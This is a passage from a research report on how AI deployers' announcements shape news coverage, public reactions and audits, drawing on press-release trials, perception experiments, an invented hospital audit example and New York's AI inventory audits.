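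| Group | Releases | What the researchers suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | Replacing an unimportant word with a synonym, such as "beverage" with "drink" |
| Matched claims | 64 | Making the headline and main claims fit the strength of the evidence |
| Causal statement | 79 | Adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Both of the changes above |

Many health studies only observe that two things occur together. If wine drinkers get cancer more often, a press officer can fairly write that wine "may increase" the risk, but would need evidence from an experiment to write that it "increases" the risk. The added sentence was usually a caveat that an observational study could not establish the cause.

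Press officers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories about the studies, and two of them coded each story without knowing which group its press release belonged to.

Press officers could refuse the suggestions, so Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, including releases whose press officers ignored the suggestions. Because chance alone determined the groups, a clear difference between them is good evidence that the suggestions caused it. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording. This is closer to what journalists read, but it loses the benefit of randomisation, because careful press officers may also handle different kinds of research.

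In the table, the first figure in each pair is for releases with the change, or with the suggestion to make it.

| Outcome | As randomised | As treated |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
| Main claims in news stories that matched the evidence | 62% v 60% (could be chance) | 67% v 39% |
| News stories with a causal statement or caveat | 15% v 10% (could be chance) | 20% v under 1% |
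| Releases that got any coverage, by whether claims matched | 55% v 55% | 58–60% in both groups |
| Releases that got any coverage, by whether they had a causal statement or caveat | 53% v 56% (could be chance) | 66% v 52% |

The two analyses give such different results for headlines mainly because the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about observational studies, 76 percent had cautious headlines when the researchers suggested matched claims, compared with 70 percent when they did not. The randomised comparison was therefore between two sets of releases that hardly differed.

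The groups differed more in their use of causal statements, which allows a rough check. About 40 percent of releases contained one when the researchers had suggested it, and 17 percent when they had not. The as-treated figures suggest that including the statement in a release makes a story 20 points more likely to have one. If so, the 23-point gap between the groups' releases should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news (0.23 × 20), and the randomised comparison found a gap of 5 points. The match may be partly luck, since some releases led to many more stories than others, but it is a reason to think that journalists were picking up the statements from the releases.

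The randomised result for headlines is harder to interpret. The improvement came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62 percent of news headlines matched the evidence. In the group that received only the suggestion about claims, 49 percent did, slightly fewer than in the control group. The trial was too small to compare the four groups reliably, so the overall gain of 4 points is weak evidence by itself.

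The researchers detected no loss of coverage when press offices worded their releases cautiously. In the as-treated analysis, releases with caveats about causality even got more coverage, but press officers may have been more willing to add caveats to studies that were sure to attract attention.

### Exaggeration in releases and in the news

The trial followed an observational study by some of the same researchers. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The researchers counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. Between 33 and 40 percent of releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of claim.

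| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from observational studies | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human research | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues caution that these figures do not prove that journalists copied from press releases, because some papers may lead the press officer and the journalist to make the same mistake independently. Journalists also made their own changes, with about one in five stories dropping an exaggerated causal claim that was in the release and nearly as many adding one that was not.

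*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) replicated the result for causal claims. It examined press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found overstated claims in 69 percent of news stories when the release overstated, compared with 16 percent when it did not. It could not replicate the result for advice, perhaps because exaggerated advice is hard to define.

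Exaggeration brought the universities little if any extra publicity. In Sumner and colleagues' sample, 57 percent of press releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

### From health research to AI deployments

These studies were about causal claims in releases from universities, journals and funders. The most important difference between those claims and a deployer's denial is probably that somebody may be disputing the denial. A reporter writing about wine and cancer often has only the release and the paper, while one writing about an insurer's software may also have patients, lawyers and former employees to call. The health findings are therefore most likely to apply on launch day, when few people outside the organisation know about the system.

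The finding about caveats may matter most for AI. When a press release contained no caveat about causes, fewer than 1 percent of news stories included one, although journalists could have learned from the paper that the study was observational. If reporters treat AI announcements similarly, early coverage will seldom mention a limitation that the deployer leaves out. A reporter could ask for the missing detail, such as how many prescriptions the doctors overseeing an app check, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

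Even when the release included the limitation, four out of five stories had no statement about causation. A hospital could therefore publish an honest announcement and still have the qualifications left out of the news, so a misleading article does not prove that the release was misleading.

The finding that caution does not reduce news coverage is less useful here, because some organisations may not want coverage. A university press office usually wants it, but an insurer facing complaints may prefer that nobody writes about its software. Adams and colleagues also counted any news story as coverage, whether friendly or critical.

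*The Monitoring Role of the Financial Press Around Corporate Announcements*, by Tsileponis, Stathopoulos and Walker, found that the financial press tones down both the positive and the negative language of companies' announcements, mostly the highly positive language. This finding is less reassuring about narrow denials than about boasts, because a reporter can cut the word "revolutionary", but fairness usually requires printing a company's denial in close to its own words.

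Many announcements get no response from reporters. In *No, issuing a press release is not a good way to get media coverage*, Binderkrantz, Jensen and colleagues traced releases from major interest groups and rarely found a direct link to a news story. Companies may do better with promotional releases. Walton College's *Why — and for Whom — Promotional Press Releases Matter* describes these as more positive, more emotional and less specific than other releases, and good at attracting coverage. A deployer that wants to avoid attention may be satisfied with a dull announcement that gets no coverage.

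### Who gets quoted about AI

*An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 33 percent of the distinct sources came from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry's share of the sources was almost twice that of academia and about six times that of government. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

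Those figures are eight years old. They show who supplied the topics and quotations but not whether reporters adopted the companies' wording, since an article about a product launch can still be hostile.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined the link between sources and tone more directly. They coded 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. For each article they recorded whether benefits or costs were more prominent, and whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers developing a product as having a stake in it.

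| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

Quoting only the developer may make an article friendlier, but the kind of article a reporter plans may also determine who is quoted. A reporter who plans a short item about a new product may call only its maker, while one who suspects a problem looks for critics. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

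Reporters can be critical without quoting a critic. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 percent of those in The New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal. In the articles that did emphasise costs, the journalists often supplied the criticism themselves.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that most articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment, and that disappointment was the more common of the two. Hype was often confined to a sentence or two connected to someone from the industry. These newspapers thus seem to have mainly quoted companies' grander claims without endorsing them.

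### The tone of AI news since ChatGPT

News coverage of AI mentioned danger more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. The share of articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The researchers also read 400 sentences containing such language. Before the release, AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and afterwards in about two-thirds. Some of the new concern was about specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to "AI risks" also became more common.

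*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares news coverage of AI across regions, using 12,924 articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 are about AI. The other 4,000, which only mention AI or matched the search by accident, serve as a comparison. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each story, reduced it to keywords and judged the story's tone.

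North American stories about AI stood out for morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. About 33 percent of them were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But North American newspapers were even more negative in the comparison articles, at 41 percent. Their AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those elsewhere, but this gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. Much of the caution therefore seems to reflect how North American newspapers write in general, with a smaller part specific to AI.

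This is weaker evidence of critical reporting than it appears. The keywords that Piper and Pearman classed as cautionary include "safety", "trust", "accountability" and "responsibility", so a story that only relayed a hospital's assurance that its system is safe and accountable could count as cautionary. The tone question concerned how each story represented AI, so the 41 percent is hard to interpret if the models also answered it for articles on other subjects. The articles end in September 2024, long before OpenAI's 2026 disclosures gave reporters many specific failures to write about.

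*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a more recent analysis by the media-monitoring company Carma, reports that 57 percent of 12,000 articles published in 2025 across 37 markets were positive. Positive coverage peaked around model launches, conferences and large investments, when companies supply most of the news. Chief executives made up 43 percent of the leading groups of commentators. Carma's summary does not explain how the company judged tone, so its 57 percent can't be compared with Piper and Pearman's figures to show a change over time.

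Findings also depend on which outlets are studied. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) analysed 3,560 articles from 13 popular Brazilian outlets, including technology and business sites. The largest topic was AI at work, with 1,089 articles. Product launches were also prominent, while wider social concerns got less space and were mostly about deepfakes and elections. However, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three leading newspapers, including Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo, that found more critical reporting than researchers had assumed. Both findings can be right, because a national newspaper has more reason to investigate AI than a product-review site does.

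None of these studies isolates the effect of a deployer's wording. They sample coverage of AI in general, including share prices, chatbots and films, and few of the articles are about a particular court's or insurer's system. They also include only published stories, so they would miss an investigation that an editor dropped because of a reassuring announcement.

### Counting critical stories

No published trial or natural experiment appears to have tested whether a deployer's wording affects the number of critical stories that follow. Individual cases cannot answer this question. STAT's investigation of naviHealth, for example, shows only that one denial did not stop reporters. The finding that readers paid less attention after self-disclosure cannot answer it either, because that study did not test journalists.

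A trial of this kind is possible, since Graves, Nyhan and Reifler have already run an experiment on newspapers. They randomly assigned newspapers to receive different messages about fact-checking, or none, and then measured how much fact-checking they covered. Messages that appealed to journalists' professional values and status significantly increased this coverage, while messages about readers' demand did not. Messages can evidently change what newspapers cover, at least when they are about journalism itself.

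A hospital chain introducing the same AI tool in many towns could run a similar test. It could send half of the local newspapers a release stating that a doctor makes every decision, and send the other half the same release plus a sentence giving the share of the tool's recommendations that doctors change. Researchers would count the critical stories in each group over the following year. Nobody would receive false information, and the result would show whether the extra figure leads reporters to ask harder questions.

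The main obstacle is the number of newspapers needed. Suppose that 30 percent of newspapers would publish a critical story after the fuller release, and 20 percent after the shorter one. The researchers would need about 290 newspapers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That total is nearly twice the number of press releases in the trial by Adams and colleagues. Few deployers deal with that many newspapers, and those that do have little reason to pay for a study that might show they had been avoiding criticism. Newspapers also copy one another, so a strong story in one town could spread to towns that received the other release.

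Researchers would also have to count both the critical stories and their share of the coverage. Suppose a plain announcement leads to 10 stories, 4 of them critical, and a reassuring one leads to 20 stories, 5 of them critical. The reassuring version leads to one more critical story, but it would look like a success if researchers measured only the critical share, which falls from 40 to 25 percent.

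## Effects on the public and on people affected

Complaints, appeals and lawsuits start with people who think something has gone wrong, many of whom never read a news story about the system. Their reactions matter most where a regulator waits for complaints, as New York City's does with hiring tools. In the RAND report *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out that American law depends heavily on private individuals to hold wrongdoers to account. For this to work with algorithms, the law must let people contest a decision, judges and juries must be willing to find fault with it, and the people affected must be willing to bring a case.

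A deployer's wording could make people less willing to act by persuading them that a decision was fair, or that a person made it. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with surveys that ask participants what they think of an invented case. In most of these surveys, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read different versions of the text.

### The same decision by a person or by AI

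Treyger and colleagues surveyed 5,000 Americans. Each read one story about a well-qualified applicant who did not get a job and another about a state that rejected an unemployed worker's valid benefits claim as possible fraud. In each story, either AI or human staff assessed the case.

In the hiring story, 65 percent of those who read about AI thought the process was unfair, compared with 23 percent of those who read about human recruiters. In the benefits story, where the rejection was plainly a mistake, the figures were 70 and 42 percent. Participants who had read about AI hiring first judged AI more harshly in the second story, but the gap was still 25 points among those who had read about human recruiters first.

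Participants suspected AI of error much more than of bias. In the hiring story, 80 percent thought the AI process might miss the best candidates, compared with 60 percent for the human process, but the two groups differed by only 3 points on whether the process might be biased. White participants also penalised AI hiring more heavily, with a gap of 45 points between the AI and human versions, compared with 37 points among Hispanic and non-white participants.

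People react this way even when they can see that the AI and the human perform equally well. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten predictions about whether borrowers would repay a loan and told them which predictions had been right. Participants rated the predictions as less accurate, fair and understandable when they came from a "statistical model" than when the same predictions came from a "credit analyst". They rated a model that treated men and women equally about the same as an analyst who wrongly rejected only women.

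In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found a smaller gap for judges. Participants read about a man who loses a claim for a refund, is refused bail or receives the maximum sentence, and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. AI judges scored 0.47 points lower than human judges in a first study of 1,710 Americans, and 0.58 points lower in a second study of 5,086, which used only the bail case. Chen and colleagues described both kinds of judge as highly competent, which may explain why the gap was smaller than in hiring. Even so, doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than a feeling that it could not understand the defendant.

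If people mainly expect AI to make mistakes, telling them that a person makes the final decision will reassure them only if they think that person will catch the mistakes. A published error rate would address their doubt more directly.

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of making an AI judge seem fairer. In the second study, giving the defendant a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and making the reasoning easy to follow raised it by 0.30. Together these increases nearly equal the gap between AI and human judges, so people should see an AI judge with both features as about as fair as a human judge with neither. But the same features also raised the ratings of human judges, so the gap remained when both kinds of judge followed the same procedure.

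Participants in this experiment only read about a hearing. In the AI version, they read that the defendant had spoken to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm. A court might therefore earn the same goodwill by announcing hearings that hardly ever change the algorithm's decisions, though it would deserve the goodwill if they did change them.

### When AI assists a person

Those experiments compared people with AI, but most deployers say that their AI helps a person decide. The clearest support for this wording comes from a Max Planck study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022). They gave participants descriptions of decisions about policing, school admissions and refugees that ranged from fully human to fully automated. Participants rated full automation least fair but also saw some unfairness in purely human decisions. They gave better ratings to a process that combined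 automation with a large human role.

That rating applies to a process in which humans really do play a large role. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches could also say "AI assists our doctors", and readers might think its reviews are much more careful than they are.

People also distinguish between the kinds of help AI can give. In a 2021 survey, 269 people in Lithuania, many of them lawyers or people with experience of the courts, considered a judge's work in terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of automation. For each stage, they chose the level of automation they thought most likely to produce a fair outcome. About 40 percent chose an intermediate level for gathering information, compared with 17 to 21 percent for each of the later stages, where respondents tended to prefer less automation.

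These respondents distinguished gathering information from the later stages, but they didn't distinguish analysing a case from deciding it. A court that says its AI "only analyses" cases may therefore get little credit for the distinction, while one that says its AI searches for relevant judgments may get more. The evidence is limited because the respondents were volunteers, and each answered questions about all four stages instead of reading one randomly chosen announcement. The survey also described gathering information as finding laws, similar cases and legal arguments, so the answers don't apply to software that ranks people in a queue.

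Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, tested a framing closer to the assurance that judges remain in charge. They told 2,864 people in the UK about an AI tool that helps judges decide on early release by rating each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Some participants read that the judge had to take the rating into account, and others read that the judge could decide whether to use it. All then said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that criminal courts should adopt the tool.

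| What participants read | Average support | Alternative version | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge may ignore the rating | 3.27 | The judge must consider it | 3.21 |
| A public institution developed the tool | 3.35 | A private company developed it | 3.14 |
| The developers corrected for discrimination | 3.24 | They made no correction | 3.25 |

Only the difference between public and private developers was too large to attribute to chance. The other results are still informative because the study was large. Given how much the answers varied, the judge's freedom to ignore the rating is unlikely to have raised support by more than about 0.14 points.

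This seems to conflict with the Max Planck study, but every participant in the UK experiment read that AI would assist judges, so the experiment did not test reactions to AI deciding alone. Perhaps people want a person to be involved and, once they know that one is, care little about how much freedom that person has. If so, most of their reassurance comes from the general phrase "AI supports judges". The rule on whether a judge may disregard the score would hardly change public opinion, though it could affect many more prisoners.

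Discussion may weaken the reassurance. After the survey, participants chatted online for seven minutes in groups of three who had all read the same description. Of the 2,687 people who chatted, 525 changed their answers, and average support among those 525 fell from 3.42 to 2.89. Averaged over everyone who chatted, the drop was about 0.1 points. Hüning and colleagues had no comparison group that waited without chatting, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But the researchers assigned chat partners at random, and people who met more opponents of the tool became more negative about it.

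### Calling it AI, an algorithm or a computer program

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found that the term used for a system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. They ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. The first compared ten terms, including "computer program", "technical system", "artificial intelligence" and "robot". The second used four stories about decisions at work from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, and changed only the word for the system. Langer and colleagues warn that organisations could choose terms strategically because of these effects.

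Langer and colleagues expected the term "artificial intelligence" to make a system sound more capable than plainer terms would, but also harder to understand. The term might therefore impress investors but worry patients, so it is not obvious which wording is best for a deployer. Claiming that a system is "not AI, only rules" could also change how much people trust it.

Lee's original 2018 study may help explain why deployers like to make a task sound clerical. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human manager at hiring and evaluating staff, but Lee found no clear difference for assigning work and scheduling shifts. A court that calls its listing software "laundry" places it among the tasks people least mind an algorithm doing. But Lee compared different tasks, not different descriptions of the same task, so the study doesn't show that describing a task as clerical would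 change anyone's mind.

Langer and colleagues ran their experiments before ChatGPT was released, when fewer people had knowingly used anything called AI, so reactions to these words may have changed since.

### Blame when a judge follows an algorithm

Critics worry that algorithms give government officials something else to blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public would accept that excuse. Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

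In Ozer and colleagues' first study, with 2,765 participants, a judge who followed an algorithm's advice received more blame than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the length of the scale. The researchers had predicted less blame. A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison a driver also received more blame, by 6 percent. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a second study of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance. The results are therefore good evidence that the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame, but weak evidence that it increased the blame.

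Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In the second study, people who blamed the judge more tended to think he should have relied more on his own judgement. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the public sees a judge who follows an algorithm as giving up part of the job, though they caution that this kind of analysis is easily confounded.

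A claim that "the judge always decides" would probably not change whom people blame, because the experiment shows that the public already readily blames the person who signs the decision. The claim may be more useful to the officials who bought the software. Green's concern was that a promise of human review moves blame from those officials to the staff who use the tool. The experiment can't show whether participants would have blamed such officials, because its story didn't mention any.

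These participants also read more carefully than most of the public would. In the second study, Ozer and colleagues kept only the two in five volunteers who passed an attention check.

### Who would complain or sue

Treyger and colleagues came closest to measuring scrutiny. They asked participants what they would do if the decision in the story had happened to them. The table covers participants who had called the decision unfair. They could choose several responses, and some said they were likely both to act and to do nothing.

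| Likely to | AI hiring | Human hiring | AI benefits decision | Human benefits decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no action | 57% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| File a complaint or appeal | 49% | 46% | 87% | 80% |
| File a lawsuit | 25% | 28% | 43% | 41% |
| Join a class action | 48% | 42% | 61% | 56% |

Where answers clearly differed between the AI and human versions, people were more willing to challenge AI. Overall, the answers give little support to legal scholars' earlier fear that people would be less willing to challenge an algorithm because they would not know whom to hold responsible.

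The table understates the difference, because its columns cover different kinds of people. In the hiring story, 1,593 participants objected to the AI process and only 600 to the human one, and those 600 may be people who complain readily about anything. A fairer comparison includes everyone who read each version:

*share who object and would complain = share who think the decision unfair × share of those who would complain*

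For hiring, this gives 32 percent of those who read about AI (0.65 × 0.49) and 11 percent of those who read about human recruiters (0.23 × 0.46). For benefits, it gives 61 and 33 percent. Most of the gap arises because people are more likely to think AI decisions are unfair, not because they are more willing to fight them.

In the hiring experiment, the version about human recruiters resembles what applicants believe when an employer uses AI without mentioning it. If real applicants react as these participants did, telling them about the AI could triple the number who object and are prepared to complain. No reassuring phrase in these experiments had an effect of that size, so an employer that wants fewer complaints has more to gain from not mentioning the AI than from describing it carefully. Employers that accept that New York's hiring law applies to them don't have that option, because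 the law requires them to notify candidates.

However, people's predictions about themselves are unreliable. About 87 percent of those who objected to the AI benefits decision said they were likely to complain or appeal, but Medicare Advantage patients appeal only a small share of their insurers' denials. The two situations differ in many ways, and a sick patient has less energy for an appeal than a survey participant imagines. The comparison between AI and human decisions may still hold if people overestimate their likelihood of complaining or appealing equally for both.

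The survey also suggests that reading about AI decisions increases support for regulation. Of the participants who had read only about human decisions, 57 percent agreed that AI decisions about individuals need greater oversight, compared with 80 percent of those who had read two stories about AI. Both AI stories ended badly for the person concerned, so stories about AI that worked well might have had the opposite effect.

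### How large the differences are

The experiments used different scales, so the last column below converts their results to a common measure. It estimates the chance that a random reader of the first description would react more favourably than a random reader of the second, where 50 percent means no difference. These rough estimates split ties evenly and, for the rating scales, assume that answers follow a bell curve.

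| First description v second | Difference in favour of the first | First preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Human v AI hiring (Treyger and colleagues) | 42 points fewer call it unfair | 71% |
| Human v AI benefits decision (Treyger and colleagues) | 28 points fewer call it unfair | 64% |
| Human v AI judge in a bail case (Chen and colleagues) | 0.58 on a 7-point scale | 59% |
| Judge decides alone v follows an algorithm (Ozer and colleagues, first study) | Less blame, by 9% of the scale | 58% |
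| Public v private developer (Hüning and colleagues) | 0.21 on a 5-point scale | 56% |
| Hearing v no hearing (Chen and colleagues) | 0.29 on a 7-point scale | 55% |
| Judge may ignore the AI v must consider it (Hüning and colleagues) | 0.06 on a 5-point scale (could be chance) | 52% |

People's reactions differ most between human and AI decision-makers, so a deployer gains most if people believe that a person made the decision. "AI assists our staff" could soften objections if people take it to mean that a person decides, and the Max Planck study suggests that some do. But telling people that the judge was free to disagree with the tool barely affected their support for it, and a judge who had an algorithm's help got no less blame when things went wrong.

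All of these results are about attitudes, but a benefits agency could test how wording affects behaviour. When a caseworker refuses a claim that software has flagged, the agency could send one of two truthful letters, chosen at random. One would say that a caseworker made the decision, and the other would add that software had flagged the claim as possible fraud. If 10 percent of people appeal after the first letter and 12 percent after the second, the agency would need about 3,800 letters of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should also compare how often appeals succeed after each letter. If the success rates were the same, the shorter letter would have been discouraging people with good cases.

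## How accountability bodies test what deployers say

A deployer could test its own wording, as in the experiment with two letters, but it has little reason to publish an unflattering result. Regulators, auditors and courts therefore have to compare its statements with its records. They can do this in five steps:

1. Restate each claim so that evidence could show it to be false.
2. Name the record that would show this.
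3. Obtain the record.
4. Compare outcomes before and after the deployment, and with those of similar organisations.
5. Ask what the announcement left out.

The restatement matters because "our AI supports staff" is true of almost any software that staff use. The restated claim, that staff would make the same decision in nine cases out of ten without seeing the AI's answer, could easily be false. It is a stronger claim than the deployer made, so failing the test doesn't prove that the deployer lied. An auditor can avoid a later argument by asking the deployer to accept or amend the restated claim before testing it.

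| Step | What it requires | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | The announcement | Anyone |
| Name the record | Knowledge of what such systems log | Engineers, former staff, specialist auditors |
| Obtain the record | A right to the documents | Courts, regulators, legislative committees and government auditors; for many public bodies, anyone who files a freedom of information request |
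| Compare outcomes | The same data from several organisations, including data from before the launch | A regulator or inspector general that covers the whole sector |
| Find omissions | Contracts, internal documents and the people affected | Anyone who can compel documents, and sometimes reporters |

### An invented hospital announcement

Suppose a hospital publishes this statement: "Our new AI tool helps nurses prioritise patients in the emergency department. It does not make decisions about care, and a nurse reviews every recommendation. Since launch we have seen only a few minor issues." The statement and all the figures about it are invented.

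| Claim | Restated so that it could be false | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| The tool helps nurses prioritise (task framing) | Seriously ill patients wait no longer for a doctor than before | Arrival and treatment times, with later diagnoses |
| It does not make decisions (denial) | The queue changes only when a nurse acts, and no instruction or target tells nurses to follow the tool | System logs, staff instructions, performance targets |
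| A nurse reviews every recommendation (human-review claim) | Nurses would usually choose the same priority without seeing the tool's | Review times, and a sample of cases that nurses judge again blind |
| Only a few minor issues (minimisation) | Staff found fewer than five serious ranking errors in 10,000 patients, and reported each within a week | Incident log, with the dates when staff found and reported each error |

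The auditor finds from the logs that the queue changes only when a nurse clicks, and finds no instruction to follow the tool, so the denial is accurate. Nurses spend a median of four seconds on each recommendation. This doesn't prove that they accept recommendations uncritically, because a nurse may have examined the patient before opening the screen. The auditor therefore needs the blind sample too.

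The incident log lists three errors, all minor. It includes only errors that somebody noticed, so the auditor also compares waiting times with those at a similar hospital without such a tool.

| Invented median waits, in minutes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, hospital with the tool | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| All patients, similar hospital | 92 | 96 | +4 |
| Seriously ill patients, hospital with the tool | 30 | 42 | +12 |
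| Seriously ill patients, similar hospital | 31 | 35 | +4 |

*estimated effect = change at the hospital with the tool − change at the similar hospital*

Waits grew by 4 minutes at the similar hospital, perhaps because of a hard winter. Subtracting that increase suggests that the tool shortened the typical wait by 10 minutes (−6 − 4) and lengthened it for seriously ill patients by 8 (12 − 4). One comparison hospital is weak evidence because the loss of an experienced nurse could have the same effect, so a careful auditor would use several. The auditor should also identify seriously ill patients by their later diagnoses, because the tool's own ranking would leave out those it had wrongly ranked as less urgent.

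The announcement left out how long the sickest patients waited. The hospital might have good reasons to keep the tool, but it would need to find out why these patients wait longer.

### New York City's chatbot

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) uses almost all of the procedure. MyCity is a public services website with an AI chatbot that answers questions about running a business and about city services. The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently over 95 percent accurate.

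The auditors found that the office had calculated this rate from a count of "user prompts recorded" rather than the number of questions people had asked. When calculated from questions asked, the rate for August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 percent. This corrects only the arithmetic, and the rate still seems to rely on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate.

The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves, asking it the same question about disposing of business waste twice. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. A handful of such tests can't establish an error rate, but they cast doubt on the office's August report, which recorded no inconsistent answers.

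The two sides also disagreed about complaints. The office said that negative feedback was about 2.25 percent of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71 percent. Both figures can come from the same 50 complaints, and neither is an error rate. Those complaints are 71 percent of the 70 ratings that users left in July and August, and about 2.3 percent of the 2,200 questions they asked. The office's percentage counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors' percentage covers only people who left a rating, and annoyed users may be more likely to do that.

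The auditors had a right to the project's records, but they asked for its planning documents over six months and never received adequate ones. They concluded that the office had managed the project poorly, which is a fair inference for documents that the city's contracts required a supplier to produce. The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations and said the auditors were applying a "rigid project management model".

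### Inventories that agencies fill in themselves

Auditors also need a list of the systems to test. New York's governments mostly rely on their own agencies to supply one, and State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli has criticised the results three times.

The first audit, in 2023, covered New York City. City & State (2023) reported that agencies had disclosed 23 algorithmic tools to the city in 2020, but the public report listed only 16. The education department had not reported software that used AI to write personalised lesson plans.

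The second, published in April 2025, examined four state agencies and found that the state had no inventory of its AI. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined otherwise. The prisons department used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), the vendor claimed to reduce bias, but the auditors could not verify that this worked, and the department had no plan to measure the error rate. The technology office replied that the state's new chief AI officer was already working on stronger governance and training. The motor vehicles department disputed some findings but agreed to the proposed changes.

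The state published its first inventory that December. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported any programs, 19 in total, and the technology office warned that it had not "independently validated" the entries. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared the list with contract records and earlier publicity. The facial recognition software was missing again. So were the State Police, although contracts showed that they used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. A police spokesperson said that the force used it "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations". This is task framing, and it doesn't explain why the entry was missing.

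Some of these gaps may be legitimate. Agencies can ask to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, and the inventory leaves out purely internal software. But the state has not disclosed how many entries it withheld. Publishing that number would reveal no secrets and would help readers judge how incomplete the list is.

In August 2026, DiNapoli's third audit, a follow-up on New York City, found that the city had only partially implemented the 2023 recommendations. Route Fifty reports that the auditors objected that the city's risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on self-reporting. The city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns about AI. It also had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

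The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation said it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. This may show real improvement, but many tools could still be missing from the report. The office's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) had similarly marked the task "Expand Public AI Reporting" as complete. The city may well have completed that task, which did not require it to list every tool.

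A law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and take public complaints. The city has budgeted for six positions but announced little else. Six people could check the inventory as Zou did, starting with the city's contracts.

### Accuracy claims by Pieces and Workado

Accuracy claims are easier to test because the deployer has already given a number. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarising hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI system. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims.

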